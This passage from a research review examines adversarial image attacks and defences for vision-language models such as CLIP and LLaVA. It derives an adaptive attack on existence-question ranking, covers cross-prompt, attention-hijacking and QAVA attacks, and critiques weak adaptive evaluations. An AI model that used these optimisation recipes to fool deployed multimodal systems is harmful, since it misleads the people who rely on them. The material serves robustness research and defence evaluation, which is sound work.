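*FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to decide how much noise to add. This defence for CLIP compares how far the encoder's output moves under weak and strong noise. If the gap is large, it treats the image as adversarial and adds the full amount of a specially computed noise. Otherwise, it usually adds much less.

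Across 16 datasets, this raised CLIP's accuracy from 0.07% to 56.86% under attacks with a budget of 1/255. Deng and colleagues give the average loss in clean accuracy as 1.1% in one place and 0.77% in another. They report a loss of 3 to 4% on one dataset for an earlier method, AOM, which treats all images alike. Query decomposition could be selective too, with the extra questions asked only about images that a detector flags. That would reduce average computation and leave open-ended answers available for most images.

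PDA changed clean VQA-v2 accuracy by less than a point in either direction, matching the best of these methods. Query decomposition has no comparable figure.

### A fair test of the trade-off

An August 2026 audit shows how misleading an unmatched baseline can be. In *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, Zheng and Kurban (2026) tested a method that favours answers a VLM repeats when the image is slightly cropped, masked or brightened. The method scored 86.2% on TextVQA, while an ordinary vote among answers with step-by-step reasoning scored 54.4%.

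The method also added short answers without reasoning, which the ordinary vote lacked. Zheng and Kurban therefore built a control that added the same number of short answers from the unaltered image. It scored 87.6%, so the whole gain of 31.8 points came from the short answers, not the altered images. On three other benchmarks, the method and the control scored within 1.4 points of each other.

A matched test of query decomposition would use the same model, images, class list, class names and descriptions in every version. It would need the two baselines missing from the 20-class test, which are open answers matched to the class list and a single prompt containing the whole list. It would also need a version that, like query decomposition, runs the model once per class, but scores how likely the model is to give each class name in reply to the open question.

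The closest equivalent to Zheng and Kurban's control is to compare those scores with the answers to existence questions. Both versions run the model once per class and rank its own scores, so a difference between them would come from the yes-or-no format.

The lists should include 20 random classes, 20 similar classes and the full set. Some photographs should show several listed objects and others none. The researchers should test each version on both the clean and the attacked copy of every photograph, so that they can compare any loss in accuracy on clean images with the gain under attack.

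If existence questions lowered clean accuracy by c points and raised accuracy on attacked images by g points, they would improve overall accuracy only if the share of attacked images was greater than c / (c + g). With a loss of 2 points and a gain of 20, that share is about 9%. For a user who expects one attack in a thousand images, the questions would be worth using with the same gain only if they lowered clean accuracy by less than about 0.02 points, unless a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

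## How would an attacker who knows about the questions respond?

Cui and colleagues tested query decomposition on images that they had built against CLIP's encoder without using the existence questions. An attacker who knew about the defence would build the image against the questions instead. Cui and colleagues report no such attack, but one can derive it from the method's definition.

### Deriving the attack

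Query decomposition gives each class a score and picks the highest, just as an ordinary image classifier does. Take the score to be the margin between yes and no. For the question q_c about class c,

s_c(x) = z_yes(x, q_c) − z_no(x, q_c)

The encoder, projector and language model turn pixel values into these logits through steps that all have gradients, so each score has a gradient too. If y is the right class, the attacker's problem is to

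maximise [max s_c(x + δ) over c ≠ y] − s_y(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attack succeeds once this quantity rises above zero, because some wrong class then outranks the right one.

With the sign reversed, the formula is the margin that Cui and colleagues already used in their CW attack on CLIP. Scoring each class separately doesn't make a model robust. CLIP also does this and picks the class with the highest score, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.47% to 4.21% under APGD at 8/255.

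Cui and colleagues also set CW's confidence parameter to zero, so the attack's objective did not reward pushing CLIP any further once a wrong class scored as high as the correct one. This may partly explain why the CW images did so little harm to LLaVA. An attack on LLaVA's own scores would continue until LLaVA's answer changed.

Some defences resist PGD only because they hide the gradient, for example by rounding values or making random choices. Query decomposition does not hide the gradient. Its questions and descriptions are fixed text, and the attacker needs only the scores, so it doesn't matter that the final choice of the top class has no useful gradient. PDA varies its wording, so an attacker has to average the loss over many samples of the wording, as Xu and colleagues did in their adaptive tests.

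The only random element in the 20-class test was the list of classes. But the list always included the right class, and a real user couldn't guarantee that without knowing the answer. A working system would probably use a fixed list, which the attacker could use as well.

### What each step costs

At each PGD step, the attacker asks about every class to find the strongest wrong one, then computes gradients for two questions, one about that class and one about the right class. With 20 classes and 20 steps, the attack takes 400 questions and 40 gradients.

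With 1,000 classes, the attacker could ask about a random sample at each step. Alternatively, they could score all the classes once, track only the few wrong classes that score closest to the right one, and check the full list at the end. An attacker who wants to push one chosen class above the right one needs only two questions per step.

The timings for QAVA, Zhang and colleagues' attack on InstructBLIP, give a rough idea of how attack time grows with the number of questions. Their ordinary end-to-end attack took 208 seconds with one question and 7,788 seconds with 50, about 37 times as long. Both versions needed 32.62 GB of graphics memory, so the extra questions didn't require a larger graphics card.

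### A worked example

Let m(x) be the right class's lead, which is its score minus the highest wrong score. Suppose the lead is 2 on the unaltered image and changes linearly with small changes to the pixels:

m(x + δ) = 2 + Σ g_i δ_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the lead for colour value i. The most damaging perturbation moves every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the lead. This leaves

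m = 2 − ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm of the gradient, is the sum of the absolute values of all the g_i. The attack fails only if ε‖g‖₁ is less than 2. For ε = 8/255, that means

‖g‖₁ < 2 × 255/8 ≈ 64

An image for LLaVA-1.5 has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 colour values, so keeping the norm below 64 would require an average gradient below about 0.0002 per value. At that limit, changing one colour value by 8/255 shifts the lead by only about six millionths, but the attack makes all the shifts go in the same direction, so they add up to about 2.

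Random noise of the same size would raise the lead in some places and lower it in others. If all the gradients were equally large, these shifts would mostly cancel, typically changing the lead by only about 0.003. A model that is very stable under noise can therefore still fail under attack.

Real VLMs aren't linear, so the gradient changes as the image does. The example therefore doesn't prove that query decomposition would fail. To find out, someone would have to measure the leads and the gradients, and Cui and colleagues report neither.

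### What decomposition would have to change

In the linear example, the smallest budget that defeats the method is m/‖g‖₁. A larger lead m helps only if the gradient norm ‖g‖₁ grows proportionally less. If existence questions raised the lead from 2 to 4 but also doubled the norm from 64 to 128, the same 8/255 attack would still work. Higher confidence in a model's answers is therefore not evidence of robustness.

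The same condition applies to each wrong class separately, and the attacker needs only one of them to overtake the right class, so adding classes to the list never makes the method harder to defeat and can make it easier.

The gradient is the product of two factors, how strongly the visual tokens respond to the pixels and how strongly the lead responds to the visual tokens. In LLaVA, the first factor depends only on the encoder and projector, so changing the question can affect only the second.

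A class description might reduce the second part. If mentioning horns and wool made the language model use many features of a sheep instead of one texture, an attacker might have to change more of the image to alter the score. Running the attack derived above with and without descriptions would test this.

Retraining the encoder addresses the first part. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA together with encoders that had learned from adversarial images and captions on a large scale. Under strong attacks, it scored an average of 28 CIDEr points higher on captioning than LLaVA with robust encoders plugged in without joint training. Query decomposition could use such an encoder too, and the two changes might work well together because they affect different parts of the gradient.

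### Many answers from one encoded image

LLaVA answers every question about an image from the same visual tokens, so twenty answers are not twenty independent pieces of evidence. If an attacker could make a photograph of a sheep produce exactly the same tokens as a photograph of a dog, the model would answer every question as if it had been shown the dog, however the questions were worded. Real attacks don't match another image's tokens this exactly, but asking questions still can't recover information that the tokens have lost.

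For methods that average or vote, such as PDA, a standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the benefit. If n answers have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, PDA's 15 answers are worth fewer than two independent ones, and no number of further questions could bring the total above two. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. An attacker would try to make it as high as possible by choosing a perturbation that causes the same error in every answer.

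A change that lowers every score equally does not change their ranking. Shared errors may even help when the damage is accidental, such as blur that makes every object harder to recognise. They do not protect against an attacker who searches for a change that lowers the score for sheep more than the score for goat.

InstructBLIP's visual tokens change with the prompt, so its answers to different questions share less visual input. But QAVA shows that an attacker can damage those tokens without knowing what the user will ask.

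### Attacking prompts that resist

Several groups have built images meant to work across many questions. The best known method is the Cross-Prompt Attack, which Luo and colleagues designed to make a model give the same reply, usually "unknown", to any prompt. It solves

min over δ_v, max over δ_t, of L(f(x + δ_v, t + δ_t), T)

where T is the target reply, t a prompt, δ_v the change to the image and δ_t a change to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The image changes to make the target reply more likely, while the prompt changes to make it less likely. An image that works against these resisting prompts should also work against ordinary ones. The researchers discard δ_t afterwards and test the image with normal text.

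The Cross-Prompt Attack was tested on OpenFlamingo-9B, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP with COCO photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual 8/255. An attempt counted as a success only if the model replied with exactly the target text. The table compares the OpenFlamingo results for this attack, which used ten prompts, with those for ordinary attacks that used one prompt or ten.

| Prompts in the test | One prompt | Ten prompts | Cross-Prompt Attack |
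|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 24% | 67% | 92% |
| Questions about the particular photograph | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| Classification | 21% | 64% | 70% |
| Captioning | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| Average | 22% | 62% | 74% |

Most of the gain came from using ten prompts instead of one. On BLIP-2, the Cross-Prompt Attack averaged 86%, compared with 71% for ten ordinary prompts. With a budget of 8/255, it averaged only 45% on OpenFlamingo.

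About half of the general questions in the test prompts have yes-or-no answers, and most of those are existence questions, such as "Does a cat appear in the image?" Luo and colleagues don't report results for existence questions separately, but the attack could not have reached a 92% success rate on the whole set if it had failed on most of them.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) used the same prompts and budget in *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*. Their attack raises the probability of a chosen word at the positions of the visual tokens and the prompt, as well as in the reply. On the question prompts, it made BLIP-2 give the target answer 87.0% of the time when the target was "yes" and 94.4% of the time when it was "no", compared with 53.6% and 57.4% for the Cross-Prompt Attack.

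### Damaging the evidence for any question

QAVA damages the language model's input by maximising the mean squared difference between the new input and the original for a few random questions. It does not aim for a particular reply.

With ten such questions and a budget of 8/255, the attack lowered InstructBLIP's score on VQA v2 from 78.00 to 44.85, slightly below the 45.70 with one question. Scores for yes-or-no answers fell from 94.29 to 73.83, and those for answers that were neither yes-or-no nor numbers fell from 66.98 to 22.11. VQA v2 contains existence questions, but Zhang and colleagues don't separate them from other yes-or-no questions. On ImageNet, the attack cut accuracy from 81.0% to 34.8%.

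QAVA took 387 seconds and 6.30 GB of memory because it does not compute gradients through the language model. It had nearly the same effect as the end-to-end attack with 50 known questions, in about 5% of the time. An attacker could use QAVA as a fast first stage and then run a few steps against the ranking itself.

### Making the model attend to the image

*Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why an attack fitted to one question often fails on another. In successful attacks on InternVL-2.5, some parts of the language model relied more on the image than on the text while producing the reply. This pattern no longer held when the attack failed on a new question.

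Their attack adds a second term to the usual loss for the target reply. The term penalises the image whenever the average attention per visual token is less than 1.5 times the average per text token. They tested it with a budget of 16/255 and five target replies, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." The table shows how often the model gave exactly the target reply to questions the attacker hadn't used. "Reworded" questions have the same meaning as the original, and "unrelated" ones belong to other images.

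| Model | PGD, reworded | PGD, unrelated | Attention Hijacking, reworded | Attention Hijacking, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.0% | 23.8% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 34.1% | 3.5% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.2% | 1.6% | 79.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 83.1% | 29.6% | 89.0% | 64.5% |

In a separate test on InternVL-2.5, removing the attention term from the attack reduced its success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%. An attack that used only one question still succeeded on 96.0% of unrelated questions.

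This study tested existence questions directly, using 100 photographs from POPE with six questions each. It used one question to build each adversarial image, with "No, there is nothing in the image" as the target reply, and tested the image on the other five. A language model judged 95.6% of the replies to these unseen questions to be wrong, compared with 39.6% under PGD and 22% on clean images.

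If the questions kept POPE's usual balance, always answering "no" would be right half the time, so the 95.6% can't be the share of wrong yes-or-no answers. The judge probably marked the reply wrong even when "no" was correct, because the reply's claim that there is nothing in the image is false. The result shows that one image can control the replies to many existence questions, but it doesn't measure how many classifications the attack would change.

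### Why a fixed reply may not change the ranking

An attack that forces the same answer to every question may not harm query decomposition. For an image of a sheep, raising the "no" logit equally in every question may make the model answer that there is no sheep, but sheep still ranks first. A uniform bias towards "yes" would also leave the ranking unchanged.

Forcing the model to answer "unknown" could have even less effect. An attack that raised only the logit for "unknown" would lower the probability of yes but wouldn't change the margin between yes and no. Real attacks change many logits, and by different amounts for different questions, so the order might still change. None of these studies measured whether it did.

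Ranking cannot protect a system that looks for only one kind of object. If airport staff asked only "Is there a knife in this image?", an attacker would only need to make the model always answer "no".

Attention Hijacking might also affect the ranking indirectly. Wang and colleagues derive an approximate limit on how much a new question can change the target word's lead over its nearest competitor. The limit is proportional to the total attention the model pays to the text. If the target word is "No" and its competitor is "Yes", that lead is the existence score with its sign reversed, so

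|s_c(x) − s_d(x)| ≤ C × (attention to the text)

for any two classes c and d, where C is a constant. An attack that pushed attention to the text towards zero would squeeze all the scores together, and small biases towards particular class names could then pick the winner. The limit relies on a linear approximation, and Wang and colleagues don't estimate the constant, so this is a possibility to test rather than a prediction.

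Yang and colleagues' attack may pose a more direct threat when the target is a class name. When the target was "dog", BLIP-2 gave that answer to 99.5% of classification prompts about images of other things. Such an image might well also score higher on "Is there a dog in this image?" than on the same question about any other class, but Yang and colleagues didn't ask about a list of classes.

### Controlling questions separately

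To reverse a ranking, an attacker has to move the answers to different questions in different directions. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed that altering a single image can have a similar effect. To protect privacy, they altered photographs so that a VLM would reply "Unknown" to questions about private details, such as a credit card number, but still answer harmless questions correctly.

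Most steps of the method make "Unknown" a more likely answer to a private question, and every ninth step also moves the answer to a harmless question back towards the original. With BLIP-2 and a budget of 16/255, the model replied "Unknown" to 93.0% of private questions and kept nearly the same answer to 92.4% of harmless ones. The method used only 20% of the private questions and 5% of the harmless ones to build the images. When the Cross-Prompt Attack was used on the private questions, the model kept only 55.3% of its answers to harmless questions.

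The harmless questions came from Luo and colleagues' general set, so the attack probably preserved the answers to some existence questions. But the two groups of questions were about very different subjects, and a simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly from the text. Query decomposition's questions about sheep and goats differ only in the class name and description. Separating them may be harder, but the attacker only has to move one wrong class above the right one, not control hundreds of answers.

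### Attackers without the model's weights

In all these results, the attacker has the weights of the model under attack. Forcing a particular reply from a different model is much harder. Images that Luo and colleagues built on BLIP-2 made InstructBLIP reply "unknown" only 8% of the time, and images built on InstructBLIP worked on BLIP-2 6% of the time. On general questions, which include the existence questions, the rates were 0% and 1%. Wang and colleagues also found weak transfer between models, for their own attack and for the older ones. Images that Bai and colleagues built on BLIP-2 changed LLaVA-1.5's answers to 10.4% of private questions.

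Attacks that only need a wrong answer can transfer better between models, especially those with similar encoders. On QAVA images built against seven related BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP models, the 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP scored between 43.41 and 48.10, about as low as the 44.85 it scored on images built against itself. LLaVA, which has a different encoder, fell from 78.32 to 63.86 at worst. Keeping the language model's weights secret may therefore give little protection if the system uses a public image encoder.

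## What have tests with adaptive attacks shown?

Cui and colleagues' test of query decomposition was not adaptive, because they built every adversarial image against the image encoder alone.

Attacks built against a separate image encoder can be much weaker than attacks on the whole vision-language model (VLM). In one test, Xu and colleagues made images this way and showed them to a VLM with no defence, which still scored 58% on ImageNet-D and 77% on VQA-v2. Under their ordinary PGD attack, which used the VLM's own gradients, it scored 25% and 45%.

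Xu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on PDA, their method of rewording a question, splitting it and combining the answers. PDA raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points against these attacks too, but there are several signs that the attacks were weak.

### Averaging an attack over many wordings

PDA's language model can write different paraphrases and smaller questions each time, so the attacker doesn't know the exact wording in advance. Expectation over transformations (EOT) deals with this by looking for one image that works against many possible wordings:

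maximise E[L(f_PDA(x + δ; p, d), y)] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here p is a set of paraphrases, d is a way of splitting them into smaller questions, and E is the average over both. There are too many wordings to compute this average exactly. At each step, the attacker therefore samples n of them and averages their gradients:

gradient ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇L(f_PDA(x + δ; p_i, d_i), y)

Suppose that for one pixel value, three sampled wordings have gradients of +0.9, −0.2 and −0.4. EOT uses their average, +0.1, and so raises the value. An attack fitted only to the third wording would lower it.

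Xu and colleagues tried averaging over paraphrases, over decompositions and over both. The table gives accuracy on each dataset.

| Attack | ImageNet-D, no defence | ImageNet-D, PDA | VQA-v2, no defence | VQA-v2, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 25% | 57% | 45% | 75% |
| EOT, paraphrases | 20% | 53% | 41% | 72% |
| EOT, decompositions | 23% | 55% | 40% | 70% |
| EOT, both | 21% | 54% | 42% | 74% |

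EOT lowered PDA's accuracy by at most 4 points on ImageNet-D and 5 on VQA-v2. Xu and colleagues conclude that PDA's gains are "not merely due to attacker mismatch", meaning that the gains don't come only from the attacker having prepared for a different wording. This conclusion would follow if the EOT attacks had come close to finding the most damaging image within the budget, but the results suggest they didn't.

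### Signs that the attacks were weak

The EOT attacks lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points without a defence and by 1 to 5 points with PDA. An attack tailored to PDA should hurt PDA more than it hurts a model that never sees the paraphrases, so these attacks seem to have been slightly stronger in general, with little effect specific to PDA.

It is also odd that the EOT attacks did more damage than PGD to the undefended model, because PGD was aimed at that model and EOT was aimed at PDA. If PGD had already found nearly the worst image for the undefended model, the EOT attacks could not have done more damage on both datasets.

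Averaging over both sources of randomness did less damage than averaging over paraphrases alone on ImageNet-D, and less than either partial attack on VQA-v2. It should have worked best, because PDA varies both. One possible reason is that two sources of randomness make the gradient estimate noisier, so the attack needs more samples per step. The differences may also be due to chance. If Xu and colleagues used 500 questions per dataset, as the scores in another of their tests suggest, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points.

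They also ran ordinary PGD with larger budgets.

| Budget | ImageNet-D, no defence | ImageNet-D, PDA | VQA-v2, no defence | VQA-v2, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 25% | 57% | 45% | 75% |
| 4/255 | 22% | 56% | 42% | 74% |
| 6/255 | 19% | 53% | 40% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 17% | 54% | 39% | 72% |

Quadrupling the attack's budget lowered PDA's accuracy by only 3 points on each dataset. But it also lowered the undefended model's accuracy by only 8 points on ImageNet-D and 6 on VQA-v2, which is surprisingly little. Undefended LLaVA-1.5 scored far lower on VQA-v2 in the tests by McDonald and colleagues and by Bhagwatkar and colleagues. Because the attack left the undefended model with 39% accuracy, the test can't show how much accuracy PDA would keep under a stronger attack.

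PDA's stability on ImageNet-D means even less, because its scores there were already close to the 50% expected from guessing. The attacks pushed the undefended model well below that level, but none did the same to PDA. Either PDA prevented this, or the attacks never found a change that misled the model in the same direction on most of the reworded questions.

### The missing details of the attack

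Xu and colleagues don't report the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts or how many wordings they sampled per step. These settings matter because a thorough attack on PDA needs far more computation than an attack on the original question. Each sampled wording involves 15 questions to the VLM, so 100 steps with ten wordings per step would take 15,000 gradient computations instead of 100.

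They also don't explain how they computed a gradient through the whole defence. The VLM's answers are words, and a small change to the image usually leaves them unchanged, so the final answer has no useful gradient. GPT-4.1-mini combines the answers, and its weights aren't public, so an attacker can't compute gradients through it. The formula includes all these stages, but the actual attack must have replaced or skipped some of them.

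The choice of loss is another difficulty. A paraphrase of "Is this rice noodle soup?" has the same correct answer, so the attacker can reuse the same loss. The smaller question "What color are the noodles?" has a different answer, so if the attack penalised "yes" for every smaller question, it would have had little effect on this one. Xu and colleagues don't say which answers their attack penalised.

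An attacker could target only the VLM's answers, not the language model. PDA's example rule for rice noodle soup fails if any one of three answers is wrong. If all five paraphrases led to rules like this, three wrong answers out of 15, one in each of three sets, might be enough to change the majority vote, unless the language model overrode the rule.

Another option is to ignore the questions and copy the internal representation of a different image:

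minimise ‖H(x + δ) − H(x*)‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x* is an ordinary photograph of something else, and H gives LLaVA's visual tokens. All 15 answers depend on these tokens, so this attack doesn't need to sample wordings or compute a gradient through GPT-4.1-mini. It might still fail at a small budget, but it would test PDA without the problems above.

### Other adaptive tests that overstated robustness

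Attacks on internal representations have beaten other defences that seemed to pass adaptive tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports stronger attacks against all 13 published defences it examined, almost all of which already had some form of adaptive evaluation.

One of these defences added random noise to an image and flagged it as adversarial if the model's class scores changed too much. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks at 8/255, and it had held up well against PGD combined with EOT. Tramèr and colleagues instead made each adversarial image produce the same class scores as an ordinary image of another class. This cut the detection rate to 17%, or 10% for a version with more kinds of noise. When they also averaged this new objective over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the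 defence detected none of the images. EOT had failed earlier because it averaged the wrong objective, and the same could have happened with PDA.

Mixup Inference is a closer parallel. It blends an image with others and averages the model's outputs. Its accuracy was 63.4% against a fixed attack and about 57% against its developers' adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues considered this small difference a warning sign. The developers had averaged several finished perturbations, each from an attack that had mostly failed. Computing the gradient through the blending at every step reduced accuracy to 43.9%, almost the same as the model's 42.5% without the defence.

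An attack's ordinary settings can greatly change the measured accuracy. A group of networks trained to give diverse predictions had a reported accuracy under attack of 48.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%. Running 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack then reduced it to zero.

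### Standard checks

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends trying several adaptive attacks and counting an image as a failure if any of them succeeds.

If one attack fools a model on 28% of images, another fools it on 30%, and both work on the same 20%, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 38%. Accuracy is then 62%, although it was at least 70% under each attack alone. Xu and colleagues report only a separate average for each attack. If an attacker could choose among their attacks for each image, PDA's accuracy would be at most 53% on ImageNet-D and 70% on VQA-v2, and probably lower.

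*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists common flaws in tests of defences. The table applies some of its checks to PDA.

| Check | Result for PDA |
|---|---|
| The attack covers the whole defence | The formula does, but the route of the gradient is unclear |
| A larger budget always makes the attack more successful | Accuracy stayed at 74% on VQA-v2 from 4/255 to 6/255 and rose from 53% to 54% on ImageNet-D from 6/255 to 8/255 |
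| Very large changes reduce accuracy to guessing | No test above 8/255 |
| Doubling the number of steps doesn't help the attacker | No step count or comparison |
| The attack works when the random choices are fixed | No such test |
| Black-box attacks do less damage than white-box attacks | Yes, accuracy was 61% to 64% on ImageNet-D and 79% to 81% on VQA-v2 |

The small reversal on ImageNet-D could come from PDA's random wording. Passing the last check is also weak evidence, because Xu and colleagues don't say that they aimed the black-box attacks at PDA. According to the checklist, a useless defence could pass every item and a good one could fail some.

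The most useful missing test would be an attack with the random choices fixed. The attacker would know the exact 15 questions in advance and could optimise the image against them without sampling. The case for PDA would be much stronger if this attack also failed, even with many steps and restarts. If it succeeded easily, PDA's protection would depend on the attacker being unable to predict the questions.

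### Splitting classification into yes-or-no decisions

Researchers had tried building a robust classifier from yes-or-no decisions before query decomposition was proposed. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined used error-correcting output codes. It trains several networks, each to detect whether an image belongs to a particular group of classes. Each class has a code, the list of correct outputs for that class, and the defence picks the class whose code is closest to the networks' actual outputs.

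The table shows a code made from seven such decisions for four classes, beside the code that existence questions would give. A 1 means yes.

| Class | Seven group decisions | Four existence questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 1111111 | 1000 |
| Goat | 0000111 | 0100 |
| Dog | 0011001 | 0010 |
| Bench | 0101010 | 0001 |

Any two of the seven-digit codes differ in four places. If one network gives the wrong answer for a photograph of a sheep, the result differs from the sheep's code in only one place and from every other code in at least three. Any two existence codes differ in only two places. If the model wrongly answers "no" to the question about the sheep, the result is 0000, which is equally close to all four classes. Query decomposition can still recover by ranking the answers by confidence, but it has no extra questions to correct the mistake.

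In its original evaluation, the output-code defence scored 57% on CIFAR-10 when an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.031, or about 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault in the test because the defence still scored nearly 40% when the limit was 0.5. Changes that large can turn every pixel grey and leave nothing to recognise, so accuracy should have fallen to about 10%.

They found that the code converted each network's output into a value between 0 and 1 and then took logarithms more than once, which made the gradient unreliable. They attacked the defence in two stages:

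1. They removed the unstable steps and used a loss based on the margin between classes. Accuracy fell below 20%.
2. They aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, made five attempts at each from different starting points, and kept any successful image found along the way. Accuracy fell below 5%.

Query decomposition would probably be easier to attack in one respect, because an attacker could use its gradient without correcting it first. The attacker could use the same targeted attempts and restarts with its margin loss.

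Query decomposition also lacks some of the features that might make output codes robust. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) reports better results against adaptive attacks when the networks are independent and the classes' codes differ in many places. In query decomposition, LLaVA answers every existence question with the same weights and visual tokens, and any two classes' codes differ in only two places.

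The comparison doesn't establish how accurate query decomposition would be under attack, because LLaVA was trained on far more data than the networks in the earlier defence, and its class descriptions might help it use features that are harder to alter. But dividing a classification into yes-or-no decisions didn't protect that defence, even with separate networks.

### Defences that adjust to stronger attacks

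Many recent defences for CLIP have also been tested only with fixed attacks. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, August 2026) compared several of them using ten-step PGD on 12 datasets. The table gives average accuracy for some of these defences and for the paper's own method, also called ReACT-CLIP. AOM corrects the encoder's output using noisy copies of the image, and SS-TPT adjusts the text prompt for each image.

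| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.52% | 3.40% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| FARE | 54.41% | 22.83% | 0.87% | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| SS-TPT | 63.27% | 55.19% | 36.66% | 24.22% | 13.10% |
| AOM | 50.60% | 55.86% | 49.62% | 30.83% | 13.33% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.92% | 59.83% |

Most of these defences stopped working as the perturbation budget grew, even though the attack was not designed to get around them. AOM was the best of the earlier defences at 1/255, but it lost more than three quarters of its accuracy by 16/255. A defence's accuracy at one small budget is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy at larger ones.

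ReACT-CLIP avoids this decline by adjusting its correction to each image. Like FPT-Noise, it measures how far the encoder's output moves under weak and strong noise. From these distances it computes

r = (d_strong − d_weak) / d_weak

ReACT-CLIP then adds a second score, which measures how much CLIP's class probabilities change when the image is slightly altered. If the total is below 0.7, it leaves the encoder's output unchanged. Otherwise, it averages the output over ten noisy copies of the image, with more noise for a larger r. It then moves the original output through this average to a point equally far on the other side.

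An adaptive attacker could exploit this design by changing the image enough to fool CLIP while keeping the total below 0.7, so that ReACT-CLIP never applied its correction. Malik and colleagues don't test this attack. They state that their attacker doesn't know about the defence, and that papers on several competing methods, including AOM, make the same assumption.

Some of the scores must be higher than the strongest possible attack would leave. ReACT-CLIP scored 58.47% at a budget of 1/255 and 59.83% at 16/255, but an attacker with the larger budget could have reused the 1/255 images to get the lower score. AOM scored higher under attack at 1/255 than on clean images, so leaving the images unchanged would have produced a lower score than the attack did.

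The choice of images can also inflate a defence's score. Attacking images that CLIP already misclassifies pushes them further from the right class. A correction designed to reverse attacks may then overshoot into the right class, so the defence gains accuracy on images that CLIP got wrong even before the attack. When Malik and colleagues included such images and used a strong correction, apparent accuracy reached 85.3% at 16/255, well above undefended CLIP's 66.5% on clean images. They therefore attacked only the images that CLIP had classified correctly and left the others unchanged.
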